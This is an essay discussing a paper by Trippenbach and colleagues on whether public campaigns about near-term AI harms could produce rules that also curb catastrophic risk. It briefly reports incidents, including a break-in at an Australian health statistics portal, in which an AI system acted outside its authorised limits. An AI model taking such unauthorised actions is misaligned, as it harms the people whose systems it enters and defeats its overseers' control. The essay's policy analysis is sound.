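An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could show four random groups the same petition for safety tests on advanced AI. One version would describe how a catastrophe would affect the reader's own town, another would explain that 100,000 signatures guarantee a parliamentary debate, a third would include both, and the fourth neither. The number of actual signatures in each group would show which addition mattered more. If the promise of a debate doubled the signatures and the local detail changed little, campaigners would do better to work on channels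 of influence than on new messages.

### Whether action on near-term harm would also prevent catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues don't want campaigners to forget about catastrophe. They argue that public anger over present harms can produce rules that also protect against greater dangers. In their example, governments might respond to suicides after conversations with chatbots by introducing safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for companies, and transparency rules with protection for whistleblowers. Once a government has inspectors and legal powers, it could extend them to catastrophic risks. The paper compares this to how separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy security combined into environmental policy.

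The authors call that comparison a guide to thinking and not a prediction. They accept that a campaign could end in age limits for chatbots or a symbolic ban, which might satisfy the public without giving regulators any new ability to inspect AI systems. A campaign could also provoke companies to organise against regulation in general.

Whether the benefits would spread depends a lot on which harm people mobilise against. Concern about chatbots that endanger children could lead to safety tests, because the harm comes from how a system behaves. The natural remedies for job loss are retraining, benefits or a tax on automation, as the Swiss citizens' assembly proposed, and none of these makes an AI system easier to control. Job loss, which came first in the message test, may therefore be the theme that contributes least to preventing catastrophe, unless workers demand slower development. Opposition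 to data centres could slow the growth of computing power, but a company blocked in one county may build in another.

Even a safety test designed for one risk may not help with another. An audit of how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager does not test whether a model could break into a power company's network. An inspector with access to the AI company could add such a test later, which is an advantage over having no inspector. But tests before release would come too late for damage that occurs during development or evaluation, as in the break-ins of July 2026. Rules that grew out of consumer protection might never cover those stages unless someone deliberately included them.

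Australia offers some support for the argument. Its government announced plans for safety duties on frontier AI companies after the break-in at the health statistics portal, a near-term harm that closely resembled the feared catastrophe because an AI system had acted outside its authorised limits. Campaigns about such incidents seem more likely to produce useful rules on loss of control than campaigns about unemployment, even if fewer people find them compelling at first.

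Trippenbach and colleagues go too far when they call mobilisation on everyday harms necessary. Britain held a summit on frontier AI in 2023 and soon set up an institute to test advanced models, without a mass movement on jobs or children. Specialists and officials can evidently get governments to take first steps. Binding rules that cost companies money or slow a country down are harder to pass, and the paper's case for public pressure is stronger there.

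Campaigners would also have to be open about what they want. A parent who signs a petition to protect children from chatbots hasn't agreed to delay AI development, and if a campaign presented her signature as support for a delay, its opponents could easily rebut the claim.
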